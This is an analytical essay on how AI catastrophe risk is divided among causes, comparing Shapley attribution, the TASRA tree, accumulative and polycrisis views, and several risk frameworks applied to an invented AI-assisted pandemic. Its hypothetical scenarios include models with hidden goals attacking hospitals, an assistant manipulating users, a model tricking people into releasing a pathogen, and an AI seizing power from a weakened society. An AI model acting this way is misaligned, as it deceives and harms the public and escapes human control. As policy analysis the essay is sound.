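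The Shapley value has a strong mathematical defence. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) recounts Shapley's proof that it is the only method that satisfies four conditions together. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable causes must get equal shares, a cause that adds nothing must get nothing, and shares worked out for separate groups of cases must add up to the shares for all of them. These conditions are sensible, but they don't settle what to count as one cause. Suppose an analyst replaces "misalignment" with two headings, one for the wrong goal and one for hiding it, and both are present in all 55 misalignment cases. Equal splitting now gives the two headings together about 41 per cent, up from 35 per cent for the single heading.

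Epidemiologists have used the same average on real diseases. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, studied ten risk factors for ischaemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) with data from 32 countries. Ten factors can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so they sampled 10,000 orders. Together the factors accounted for 88.6 per cent of strokes, including 23.0 per cent for high blood pressure and 19.5 per cent for physical inactivity.

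To get those figures, Ferguson and colleagues had to assume a diagram of which factors affect which. Inactivity can raise blood pressure, for example, and so cause strokes indirectly. When they left out such indirect routes, inactivity's share fell to 16.5 per cent. They warn that any assumed diagram is at best a rough approximation, and that some of its arrows may point the wrong way, as when people drink less after a heart diagnosis.

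### Two worlds with the same shares

The calculation for the 100 catastrophes assumed that every listed cause was necessary. If instead any one of them would have been enough, then in a case that lists misuse and misalignment, the model would have attacked the hospitals without the gang, and the gang would have attacked them using an obedient model. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) calls such causes redundant, because removing one leaves another that still produces the outcome.

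| | Misalignment | Misuse | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share under equal splitting | 35 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| Prevented by removing this cause alone, if every listed cause was necessary | 55 | 55 | 60 |
| Prevented by removing this cause alone, if any listed cause was sufficient | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The shares in the first row are correct whether any one cause is sufficient or every cause is necessary. If any one is sufficient, removing misalignment first prevents 20 catastrophes and removing it last prevents 55. These two numbers swap if every cause is necessary, so the average over all six orders is 35 in both cases. Game theorists call two such problems duals, and *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) credits Funaki (1996) with the general result that duals have equal Shapley values.

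If a government could eliminate only one cause, the best choice would depend on how the listed causes combine. If every listed cause is necessary, eliminating structure is best and prevents 60 catastrophes. If any one of them is sufficient, eliminating misalignment is best and eliminating structure is worst. Misalignment has the largest share in both cases, by a small margin.

The benefit of removing two causes together also depends on whether each cause is necessary or sufficient. If every cause is necessary, removing both structure and misalignment prevents 85 catastrophes. This is fewer than the sum of their separate effects, 60 and 55, because 30 catastrophes are counted in both figures. If any cause is sufficient, removing both prevents 45, although the separate effects add up to only 30. In the other 15 cases, both causes were present and either would have been enough, so removing only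 one would not have prevented the catastrophe.

To choose between the two worlds, or some mixture of them, an analyst needs a causal model of what would have happened in each case without each cause. A list of causes doesn't contain such a model, and even good data on groups may not supply one. Pearce and Greenland imagine two people, one who falls ill after exposure to either of two hazards and one who falls ill only after exposure to both. If both people are exposed to just one of the hazards, one person falls ill whichever hazard it is, and if they are exposed to the two together, both fall ill. Two people who were each sensitive to a different hazard would produce the same counts.

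An analyst without a causal model can still give a range for how many catastrophes removing one cause would prevent. If the list of causes is complete and removing one creates no new catastrophes, removing misalignment prevents at least the 20 cases in which it is the only cause and at most the 55 in which it appears. The range is 15 to 55 for misuse and 10 to 60 for structure.

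## The TASRA decision tree for societal-scale AI harm

An analyst who wants one heading for each catastrophe, instead of weights or a range, can use a decision tree. *TASRA* (2023), by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, provides one for AI. It classifies "societal-scale" harms, which affect a whole society and not just particular people, with up to five yes-or-no questions. The analyst stops at the first "no", so the order of the questions works as a precedence rule.

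| Question | Heading if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| 1. Is a unified group, such as a company or a military, primarily accountable for creating the AI technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: "bigger than expected" |
| 3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: "worse than expected" |
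| 4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference |
| 5. Are they primarily state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation |

If all five answers are yes, the harm is Type 6, state weaponisation.

Critch and Russell's example of Type 1 is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. They illustrate the next three types with short stories. In the Type 2 story, a social media company generates artificial hate speech to train its filters, the text leaks, and people who want to incite hatred reuse it. In the Type 3 story, an email assistant learns that users accept more of its suggestions when it makes them nervous, and over several years much of the population becomes distrustful. In the Type 4 story, a company keeps a profitable system running after employees complain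 that nobody has checked whether it benefits users.

Malice is one of several causes in the hate speech story, so a coder using a taxonomy whose first question is about intent might classify it as misuse. Under TASRA, the coder instead stops at the second question, because the company did not expect its test data to affect society at all.

None of the five questions is about the AI system's own goals, so misalignment has no category of its own. Critch and Russell discuss it mainly under Type 3. In the invented attack on hospitals, a race between two companies, a model's hidden goal and an extortion gang all played a part. One company built the model and expected it to have a major impact. The attack is Type 3 if the company's managers thought the model was safe, and Type 4 if they knew that cutting the safety tests was dangerous. The gang doesn't affect the classification. Neither does the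 race, because the first question is about who created the technology, not why they hurried.

### A state uses what many people built

Suppose thousands of volunteers and a dozen companies in different countries contribute to free software for controlling swarms of drones. Nobody leads the project. A government downloads the software and uses it to massacre an ethnic minority.

The coder first asks whether a unified group is primarily accountable for creating the software. No such group exists, so the coder classifies the massacre as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, and never asks whether anyone intended harm or acted for a state.

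Now suppose the coder asks about intent and state action first. The same massacre is then classified as state weaponisation, because somebody meant to kill and did so on behalf of a government. The shared software and the government may both be but-for causes, since the government would not have had such a weapon without the software, and nobody would have used it for a massacre without the government.

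Moving the questions to the top would not quite be enough to get this result, because questions 4 and 5 are about the creators, and the government only used the software. The coder would also have to reword them to include users. Critch and Russell's description of Type 6 already refers to AI "deployed by states", so it fits the massacre better than the question leading to Type 6 does. Type 1 has a similar mismatch, because the first question is about accountability for creating the technology, but the description says that nobody is uniquely accountable for its "creation or use". Here one government is clearly accountable for the use. The questions therefore lead to Type 1, but a coder who compared the descriptions might well choose Type 6.

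The same ambiguity affects one of Critch and Russell's examples. They illustrate criminal weaponisation (Type 5) with delivery-drone software that someone modifies so the drones can carry explosives. If "the creators" are the company that wrote the delivery software, the coder stops at question 2 or 3, before reaching Type 5. The example fits Type 5 only if modifying the software makes the criminals its creators.

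### Which questions can move

Questions 2, 3 and 4, as worded, can't come before question 1 because they are about what the creators expect or intend, and thousands of loosely connected contributors may have no shared expectation or intention. Critch and Russell criticise Roman Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy for assuming that a system's creators always have a unified intention. Question 5 is easier to move, since a coder could find out whether most contributors worked for governments without knowing what they wanted. But the answer alone would not show that anyone had built a weapon.

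Once the coder has identified a unified creator, the remaining questions can be asked in a different order. Suppose an army writes a program to destroy one enemy radar station and kill its crew. It expects no wider effect, but the program spreads and shuts down power grids around the world. In TASRA's order this is Type 2, because the army did not expect a major impact on society. If the question about intent came second, the coder would answer yes, go on to the question about state actors and choose Type 6.

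Swapping questions 2 and 3 would leave Type 2 ("bigger than expected") almost empty. Creators who expect no major impact on society will rarely expect a substantial risk to it, so nearly all Type 2 harms would fall under "worse than expected" instead.

### The reasons for the order

Critch and Russell based the tree on accountability because they think it helps people see where new risks may emerge and which policies might work. They also wanted to look beyond the misalignment of a single system, the focus of most earlier research.

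Critch and Russell also wanted to leave no gaps. Safety engineers use fault trees, whose branches at each step cover every possibility, so the endpoints together cover every way a system could fail. TASRA follows the same principle. Types 2 to 6 all depend on what a creator expected or intended, and Type 1 covers any harms that have no such creator. Critch and Russell acknowledge that a taxonomy can cover every case without being useful, as would one that sorted harms by whether the day of the month was a prime number.

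These are good reasons to have a Type 1, but weaker reasons to give it priority over state weaponisation. In the drone massacre, the government is accountable, yet the heading directs attention to the people who wrote the software. A catch-all category can also prevent gaps when it comes last, as long as the earlier questions make sense for technologies without a unified creator. Whether anybody used the system to cause harm is one such question.

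Critch and Russell assign no probabilities to the six types and do not count cases, so their paper does not distort risk shares. The order of the questions would affect shares only if someone used the tree to count harms. In a hypothetical set of 100 equally likely harms, 40 come from technologies with no unified creator. In 15 of those 40, a state deliberately used the technology to kill people. Another 10 harms meet all five conditions for Type 6, state weaponisation. In TASRA's order, diffusion of responsibility accounts for 40 per cent of the risk and state weaponisation for 10 per cent. If the coder asks about deliberate use by states first, and the other 60 harms keep their classifications, each type accounts for 25 per cent.

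### Catastrophes without a decisive moment

Much of the literature on existential risk focuses on a single event that ends or permanently cripples civilisation. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". The standard example is a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources to make as many paperclips as possible, killing everyone in the process.

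Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis. On this view, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that interact and gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas is minor. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which describes a related threat, traces the idea of a slow catastrophe to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 about a "whimper" in which evolutionary development erodes humanity's potential or core values.

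Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, riots break out among people who no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

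A decisive-event rule, which classifies a catastrophe by the one event that settled the outcome, would probably classify this scenario as a cyberattack. It would then attribute none of the risk to unemployment, surveillance and distrust, the long-term causes that, on Kasirzadeh's account, made the attack fatal. A stricter rule that required the event to be sufficient on its own might exclude the scenario altogether, so those causes would still not be counted.

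Under TASRA the same scenario is probably Type 1, since many systems with many makers caused the damage. Critch and Russell's longest story is similar. Companies automate their management to keep up with competitors, and the automated firms increasingly trade with one another until they form a "production web" that can run without people. Living standards rise for years. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, people depend on them too much to shut them down. TASRA can classify this harm even though the story has no decisive moment.

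TASRA's order favors gradual causes only if the coder treats all the systems together as "the AI technology". If the coder looks only at the program that attacked the power grids, and a single criminal group wrote that program to cause mass harm, the 2040 catastrophe is Type 5.

### The polycrisis argument

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, reaches a similar conclusion to Kasirzadeh's but sets out the argument as three claims:

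- AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, the spread of biological weapons, accidents, unemployment and concentration of wealth.
- These harms will interact, so that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone.
- The combined damage will be great enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

Bales assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to respond, and that no AI agent has unlimited ambitions like the paperclip maximizer's. The argument is therefore meant to hold even if the usual story about superintelligence is wrong.

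The second claim rests mostly on the idea that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people have the most power to act, but they can protect themselves from many of the harms and so may have less reason to act than anyone else. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is.

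Interactions like these make it hard to assign each harm a share of the total damage. If a cyberattack causes a blackout and disinformation leads people to ignore official instructions, the extra damage is attributable to both, just as some cancers are attributable to both smoking and alcohol.

Bales describes three routes from polycrisis to existential catastrophe. Power may become so concentrated that a few rulers or companies keep it permanently. People may hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody can steer society any more. Or an AI system may seize power from a society too weak and divided to stop it, where a healthier society would have succeeded. A decisive-event rule would classify that last catastrophe as AI takeover and would not count the polycrisis that let the takeover succeed.

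Bales claims only that all this is plausible enough to deserve more study. He deliberately concentrates on how things could go wrong and mostly sets aside ways AI might help, such as improving defences against cyberattacks. The paper therefore gives a reason to list polycrisis as a threat, but no basis for estimating its share of the risk.

### Single-event rules in practice

Some official definitions already require a single event. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines catastrophic risk partly as the risk that an advanced model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of property damage, in "a single incident". The model need only contribute to the harm, but one incident must reach the threshold by itself. A thousand separate incidents that each killed five people would not qualify, although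 together they would kill 5,000.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a looser version. To qualify for the closest tracking, a risk must meet five criteria, including being "measurable" and "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can qualify if nobody could feasibly reverse it, but OpenAI must also be able to test for the capability behind it. When OpenAI introduced these criteria, it removed persuasion from the framework, explaining that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It continued to address persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. The criteria may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting the framework in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

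### Can anyone act on a diffuse cause?

The best defence of single-event rules is that diffuse causes are hard to test for and act on. A company can check before release whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon, and can delay the release if it does. It has no comparable test for whether the model will contribute, alongside hundreds of other products, to a loss of public trust over ten years. Even if it had one, withdrawing its model might change very little.

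People who worry about gradual harm concede much of this. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer checking them one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the replies may make other explanations harder to consider. If the person became isolated, it would be hard to tell whether the assistant had caused it or the person had turned to the assistant out of loneliness. Li and colleagues observe that a failure with a clear record is easier to reproduce and to assign to a team.

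Critch and Russell's proposals for Type 1 also suggest that acting on it would be hard. They call for institutions that can monitor how algorithms interact worldwide, and for a new discipline that combines control theory, economics, law and other fields, neither of which an official could use next year. Sudden catastrophes may also deserve more attention than gradual ones, even if both are equally likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that if superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, humanity probably gets only one chance to respond correctly. A slow decline may leave time to notice and fix mistakes, at least in its early stages.

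Kasirzadeh answers the objection about complexity by suggesting that governments could monitor several sectors at once for signs of accumulating disruption, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Kasirzadeh admits that accumulative risks are harder to model than single events and that the warning thresholds don't exist yet. Critch and Russell give a more encouraging precedent, lead in food. Small amounts can damage mental health over time, although nobody would notice the lead in any one meal, and regulators dealt with this by testing food. But they could measure lead and knew what it did, and nobody can yet do the same for an AI system's effect on public trust.

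Gradual harms are hard to test for, which is a good reason for a company to leave them out of its release tests, but it is not evidence that they are unlikely. An analyst who calculated risk shares from the categories companies test for would give gradual harms a share of zero, however large the danger.

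## How different taxonomies would file an AI-assisted pandemic

Several AI companies test their models before release to see whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Most taxonomies of AI risk cover that danger in some way, so a pandemic that begins with such help is a good case for comparing the taxonomies.

In an invented scenario, a company that has fallen behind two competitors releases its new model four months early, before finishing the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests). A small group that wants to kill as many people as possible gets past the unfinished safeguards, makes a pathogen with the model's help and releases it, and millions die. The model has no hidden goal, unlike the one in the invented attack on hospitals. In this scenario, the group would have failed without the model, finished safeguards would have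 stopped it, and the company would have finished them if it had not been racing. The group's intent, the weak safeguards and the race are therefore all but-for causes of the deaths.

### Sorting by who meant harm

Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. They discuss bioterrorism under malicious use, so the scenario goes there, although the early release would also fit under AI race and the unfinished safeguards would fit under organizational risks. They call all four categories "proximate causes", but the term fits the race poorly here because its effect came months before anyone fell ill.

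The malicious use heading covers more than the attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues also use it to discuss a research team that publishes a model with biological capabilities in the hope of saving lives, even though someone else could repurpose the model for weapons. Their remedies for malicious use include better biosecurity, restricted access to the most dangerous models, and legal liability for developers whose systems cause damage. Liability would have given the company in the scenario a reason to finish its safeguards.

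Someone who read only that list would still miss the remedies for the race, such as safety regulation and coordination between countries, and those for careless organisations, such as outside audits. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the four sources of risk "also interact with each other in complex ways", as in their example of the race and the leaked system, and they don't suggest stopping at one list.

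Shah and colleagues, who set out Google DeepMind's approach, also sort risks mainly by which actor has bad intent, so the scenario counts as misuse. Like the attack on hospitals, it isn't a structural risk by their definition, because stopping the group would have prevented it.

The pandemic might also count as misalignment, which Shah and colleagues define as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. If the model recognised what the group was planning and helped anyway, it seems to meet that definition, since their notion of "knowing" is very broad and doesn't require the model to hide anything. If the group disguised its purpose, the model's help looks more like a mistake. But Shah and colleagues limit mistakes to short sequences of outputs that directly cause harm, and here the group still had to do the laboratory work. Whether the pandemic falls under one heading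 or two could therefore depend on what the model "knew", which investigators might never establish.

When a risk is classed as misuse, the developer first tests whether the model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the developer protects it from theft, trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use and may limit access to vetted users. A red team then tries to get past these safeguards. The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe, either because it can't do the harm or because its safeguards withstand attack. The company in the scenario could not honestly have made either argument.

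Shah and colleagues call their areas "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" and advise combining measures in mixed cases, but that advice doesn't help much with the race. They leave structural risks out of scope because each often needs its own solution, and many need new norms or institutions that a developer can't easily provide. They do say that wider agreement on safety standards is important to prevent a race to the bottom.

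The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, so the scenario goes there too. The report discusses competitive pressure under risk management, as one reason developers may put speed ahead of safety, but doesn't make it a risk category. One company's early release doesn't fit the systemic category either, which covers harms from widespread use of AI across society, such as job losses.

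The report describes its categories as "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive". It makes no policy recommendations and says that including a risk does not necessarily mean it is likely, severe or in need of action, so its categories do not create a duty to act. It does record that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

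### Sorting by the weapon

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code applies to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. It lists four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

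An AI-assisted pandemic is a CBRN risk because of the weapon involved. That heading covers "attacks or accidents", so an analyst can classify the scenario without first deciding whether anyone intended harm. AI-assisted bioterrorism is also a "systemic" risk in the EU Code, but not in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which has a footnote about the difference. If two studies each used one of these definitions, their estimates of the "systemic" share of AI risk could differ widely for that reason alone.

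For a CBRN risk, a company that signs the Code agrees to:

- write scenarios of how the harm could come about
- test the model, with testers at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people who might misuse it
- estimate the probability and severity of the harm
- set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached
- hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, as necessary, if the risk is not acceptable
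- report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The Code describes the five broad types of risk behind its list, such as risks to public health and to public security, as "distinct but in some cases overlapping". The scenario belongs to both. Overlap among the four specified risks matters less, because companies have to assess all four for every model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must repeat the process until all the risks they have identified are acceptable. A company that assesses the scenario as a CBRN risk must therefore still check for loss of control.

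Whether a risk is on the list affects what companies must do. They must set capability tiers for the four specified risks. They have to identify any other risks themselves, and may use different criteria for those if tiers don't suit. Racing between companies is not one of the four, but it could still enter an assessment as a contributing source of risk, since the Code's non-exhaustive list of sources includes release strategies, guardrails that attackers can remove, and the number and motivation of malicious actors. The duties would also have affected the race indirectly, because the company would have had to complete a full assessment before releasing the model.

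Developers' own frameworks often combine both ways of sorting. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, describes Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as covering three kinds of misuse (CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation), machine-learning research and development, and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment. The scenario counts as misuse because the group intends harm, and as CBRN because the weapon is biological. The framework relies on "Critical Capability Levels", ability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous and would need the extra safeguards that Shah and colleagues describe.

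The institute's description of these domains includes no rule for risks that fit more than one. A model could presumably reach thresholds in several domains, since each concerns a different ability. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical risks together but treats nuclear and radiological risks as a subject for further research, so its "biological and chemical" figures would not cover the same events as the other company's "CBRN" figures.

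| Scheme | Heading for the scenario | Text on overlap | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Malicious use | Sources of risk "interact with each other in complex ways" | Suggested remedies, including biosecurity, limited access and developer liability |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, perhaps also misalignment | "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive" | Capability tests, safeguards, red-teaming and a safety case |
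| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malicious use | "not exhaustive or mutually exclusive" | No duties |
| EU Code (European Commission) | CBRN | Types of risk are "distinct but in some cases overlapping" | Scenarios, tests, estimates, tiers, a release decision and a report, with three other risks also assessed |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Future of Life Institute) | Misuse, CBRN | None in the institute's description | Extra safeguards if the model reaches a threshold |

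The main heading is misuse, malicious use or CBRN in every row, and never the race. An analyst who counted many scenarios like this one by main heading would give the race a share of zero under all five schemes. That agreement could easily pass for independent evidence that the race matters little, but it comes from similar rules, under which a malicious user or a biological weapon takes priority over anything that happened earlier. (TASRA's questions, by contrast, concern what the developer expected and would ignore the group.)

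### The same deaths under other headings

The five schemes agree less if the cause of the pandemic changes but the pathogen and death toll stay the same. In one variation, a well-meaning laboratory uses the model for vaccine research, the model gives bad safety advice, and the pathogen escapes. In another, the model forms the plan itself and tricks people into carrying it out.

| Scheme | Accidental escape | The model's own plan |
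|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No close fit | Rogue AIs |
| Shah and colleagues | Mistakes, if the advice directly caused the escape | Misalignment |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunctions (reliability) | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| EU Code (European Commission) | CBRN | CBRN and loss of control |
| Frontier Safety Framework (Future of Life Institute) | Unclear, since CBRN comes under misuse | Misalignment |

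Some of these entries are debatable. For example, the accident is hard to place in Hendrycks and colleagues' taxonomy because its organizational risks mainly concern organisations that develop AI, and this laboratory only uses it.

The EU's CBRN heading applies to all three versions, which suits an official who wants to know how much of the danger involves biological weapons or pathogens. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to watch the users or the model. A single share for "AI-assisted pandemics" would combine events that call for different precautions.

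### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist "superforecasters", invited for their strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, had reached certain levels of ability.

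| Assumption | Median expert estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

A yearly chance of 0.3 per cent means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5 per cent means one every 67 years. The superforecasters' results were similar.

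Most of the experts thought AI would reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, but by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. Taken literally, the survey implied that the experts should now put the risk at about 1.5 per cent.

A later survey gives some reason to doubt that they would. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters and 47 experts in biosecurity or virology. The forecasters' median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, although this question also counted outbreaks that caused at least $1 trillion in damage. Different people took part, so the two surveys don't show anyone changing their mind. But they suggest that forecasters' estimates of how high the risk would be if a model achieved a test result can be a poor guide to what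 forecasters believe once a model has achieved it.

The forecasters in the second survey also predicted the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to the internet and LLMs, 5.2 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with the internet alone. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent with LLMs and 12 per cent without. When 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

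The trial is weak evidence that AI gives no help. Those percentages represent only about four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also used LLMs from summer 2025, and much stronger ones have come out since. The forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25 per cent with LLMs and 5 per cent without, the outbreak risk would be 0.7 per cent.

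Neither survey measures the risk of the hypothetical pandemic. An epidemic with 100,000 deaths is far smaller than one that kills millions, and Parry and colleagues count accidental leaks as well as deliberate releases, so only part of their estimate belongs under misuse. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers deliberate attacks by individuals separately and suggests that AI help might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such attacks from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent.

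### An increase that belongs to AI, biology or both

Suppose the first survey's figures of 0.3 and 1.5 per cent are right, AI plays no part in the 0.3 per cent baseline, and none of the extra 1.2 percentage points would exist without AI. Every epidemic also needs a pathogen and people with the means to make or release it, and an analyst can file these factors under "biology". The analyst could then divide the 1.5 per cent in several ways.

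| Rule | AI | Biology | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes every case it contributes to | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Biology takes every case | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each shared case counts under both | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Each shared case is split equally | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

If each epidemic is filed under only one heading, AI accounts for either 80 per cent of the risk or none of it, depending on which heading takes precedence. In a government with separate offices for AI and for pandemics, each office could count AI-assisted epidemics under its own heading. Adding the two headline figures would then give 2.7 per cent and count those epidemics twice.

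The survey's design makes the increase look like an AI risk, because the forecasters imagined different levels of AI ability. If they had instead held AI fixed and assumed much cheaper gene synthesis, which produces custom genetic material, any increase would have looked like a biological risk, although some of the same attacks might have needed both AI and cheaper synthesis. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of gene synthesis was halving about every 15 months.

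In the survey, safeguards on AI models and screening by companies that sell genetic material together lowered the estimate from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent. Either an AI regulator or a biosecurity agency could also cite the whole reduction of 0.85 percentage points as a reason to fund its work.

The table's assumptions may also misstate AI's part in the 1.5 per cent. It could be larger than 1.2 points, because forecasters thinking about 2028 probably expected some help from AI even in the baseline. But a world in which AI had reached expert level by early 2026 might also differ in other ways that raise the risk, such as faster progress in biology, and AI's own contribution would then be smaller.

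### Headings as a way to organise remedies

Shah and colleagues say they group pathways to harm that developers can address with similar measures. Misuse is a reasonable heading for the pandemic for that purpose, because a developer can use refusals, monitoring and limits on access against a malicious group. None of the five schemes was designed to divide a total into shares, and the misuse heading doesn't assign any, so it would be unfair to criticize it for giving the race a share of zero.

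*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) goes further in avoiding a ranking. It draws 13 categories and 50 sources of risk from 86 academic papers, lists the categories alphabetically instead of by severity, and notes that systemic risks rarely have a single source. It is also meant to help policymakers set priorities among the categories, but to do that they would have to decide where the pandemic belongs. The closest match is "Warfare", because its description includes biological weapons, but an official worried about terrorists might not look there.

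A taxonomy can also cause remedies to be overlooked even when no one assigns percentages to the risks. A government that adopted Shah and colleagues' plan would leave out structural risks, as the plan does, even though a government, unlike a developer, could regulate the AI race.

The choice of heading can also lead people to the wrong remedy. If investigators decided that the model had knowingly helped the group, they might call the pandemic an alignment failure and ask for better-aligned models, since a model that followed its developer's intentions more reliably would have refused. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that alignment techniques can also make misuse easier. They argue that this need not happen in principle, though reducing the danger also requires other measures, such as more robust models, controls on what models can do and, above all, good governance.

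### Recording the whole pathway

Chin proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions and then mapping the steps that lead to harm. The third column below gives Chin's entries for CBRN risks in general. The last column gives entries a coder might choose for the invented pandemic after considering the race as well as the attack.

| Dimension | What it records | Chin's entry for CBRN | The invented pandemic |
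|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the harm is deliberate | Intentional | Deliberate attack, careless release of the model |
| Competency | Whether AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent | Useful help, failed safeguards |
| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both are the source | Humans | Both |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause it | Single-agent | Several, counting the competing companies |
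| Linearity | Whether it follows a direct chain or involves feedback | Linear | Direct chain, with feedback in the race |
| Reach | Whether it mainly affects those involved or outsiders too | Internalized | Mostly outsiders |
| Order | Whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect | First-order | Direct effect of the attack, knock-on effect of the race |

The two columns differ partly because Chin describes a typical attack rather than one that results from a race. Chin also gives CBRN risks only one entry per dimension, so each row still needs a small precedence rule when there are several causes. The entry for reach, "internalized", is hard to accept even for a typical attack, because Chin defines such harm as mostly confined to those directly involved in the activity, and nearly all the victims of a pandemic would not be involved.

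Recording more than one entry is useful because Chin lists measures for each, and the hypothetical pandemic requires measures against both intentional and unintentional harm. Those for intentional harm include checking who a developer's customers are and disrupting malicious use. Those for unintentional harm include better accountability and analysis of the causes of AI incidents.

In the second part of the method, Chin identifies a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN risks, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin's example follows a biological design tool (an AI system specialised for biology) from its development, through a malicious actor's use of it, to a pandemic. The example includes early measures to limit what the tool can do and later ones to make a pandemic less likely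 or less severe.

The race appears in a different pathway, for geopolitical risk, which ends in war. Mapping the invented pandemic would mean adding a race to the start of the biological pathway:

race → early release → weak safeguards → help for the group → release of the pathogen → pandemic

A taxonomy can count all of these causes instead of choosing one. A regulator could slow the race or forbid early release, the developer could strengthen the safeguards, the police could look for the group, and health agencies could prepare to contain the outbreak. Companies that sign the EU Code already agree to do something similar, which is to model the pathways that could lead to each systemic risk.

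Chin assigns no probabilities and warns that each pathway shows only one way the harm could happen. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, a 10 per cent chance that a group then tries to use it for an attack, a 20 per cent chance that the group succeeds in releasing a pathogen, and a 25 per cent chance that a pandemic follows. The chance of the whole chain is

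0.4 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

Halving any one of the four probabilities halves the result to 0.1 per cent. The 40 per cent step therefore matters no more than the 10 per cent one, and an official choosing between them would need to know which is cheaper to halve.

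## Existential-risk estimates broken down by cause

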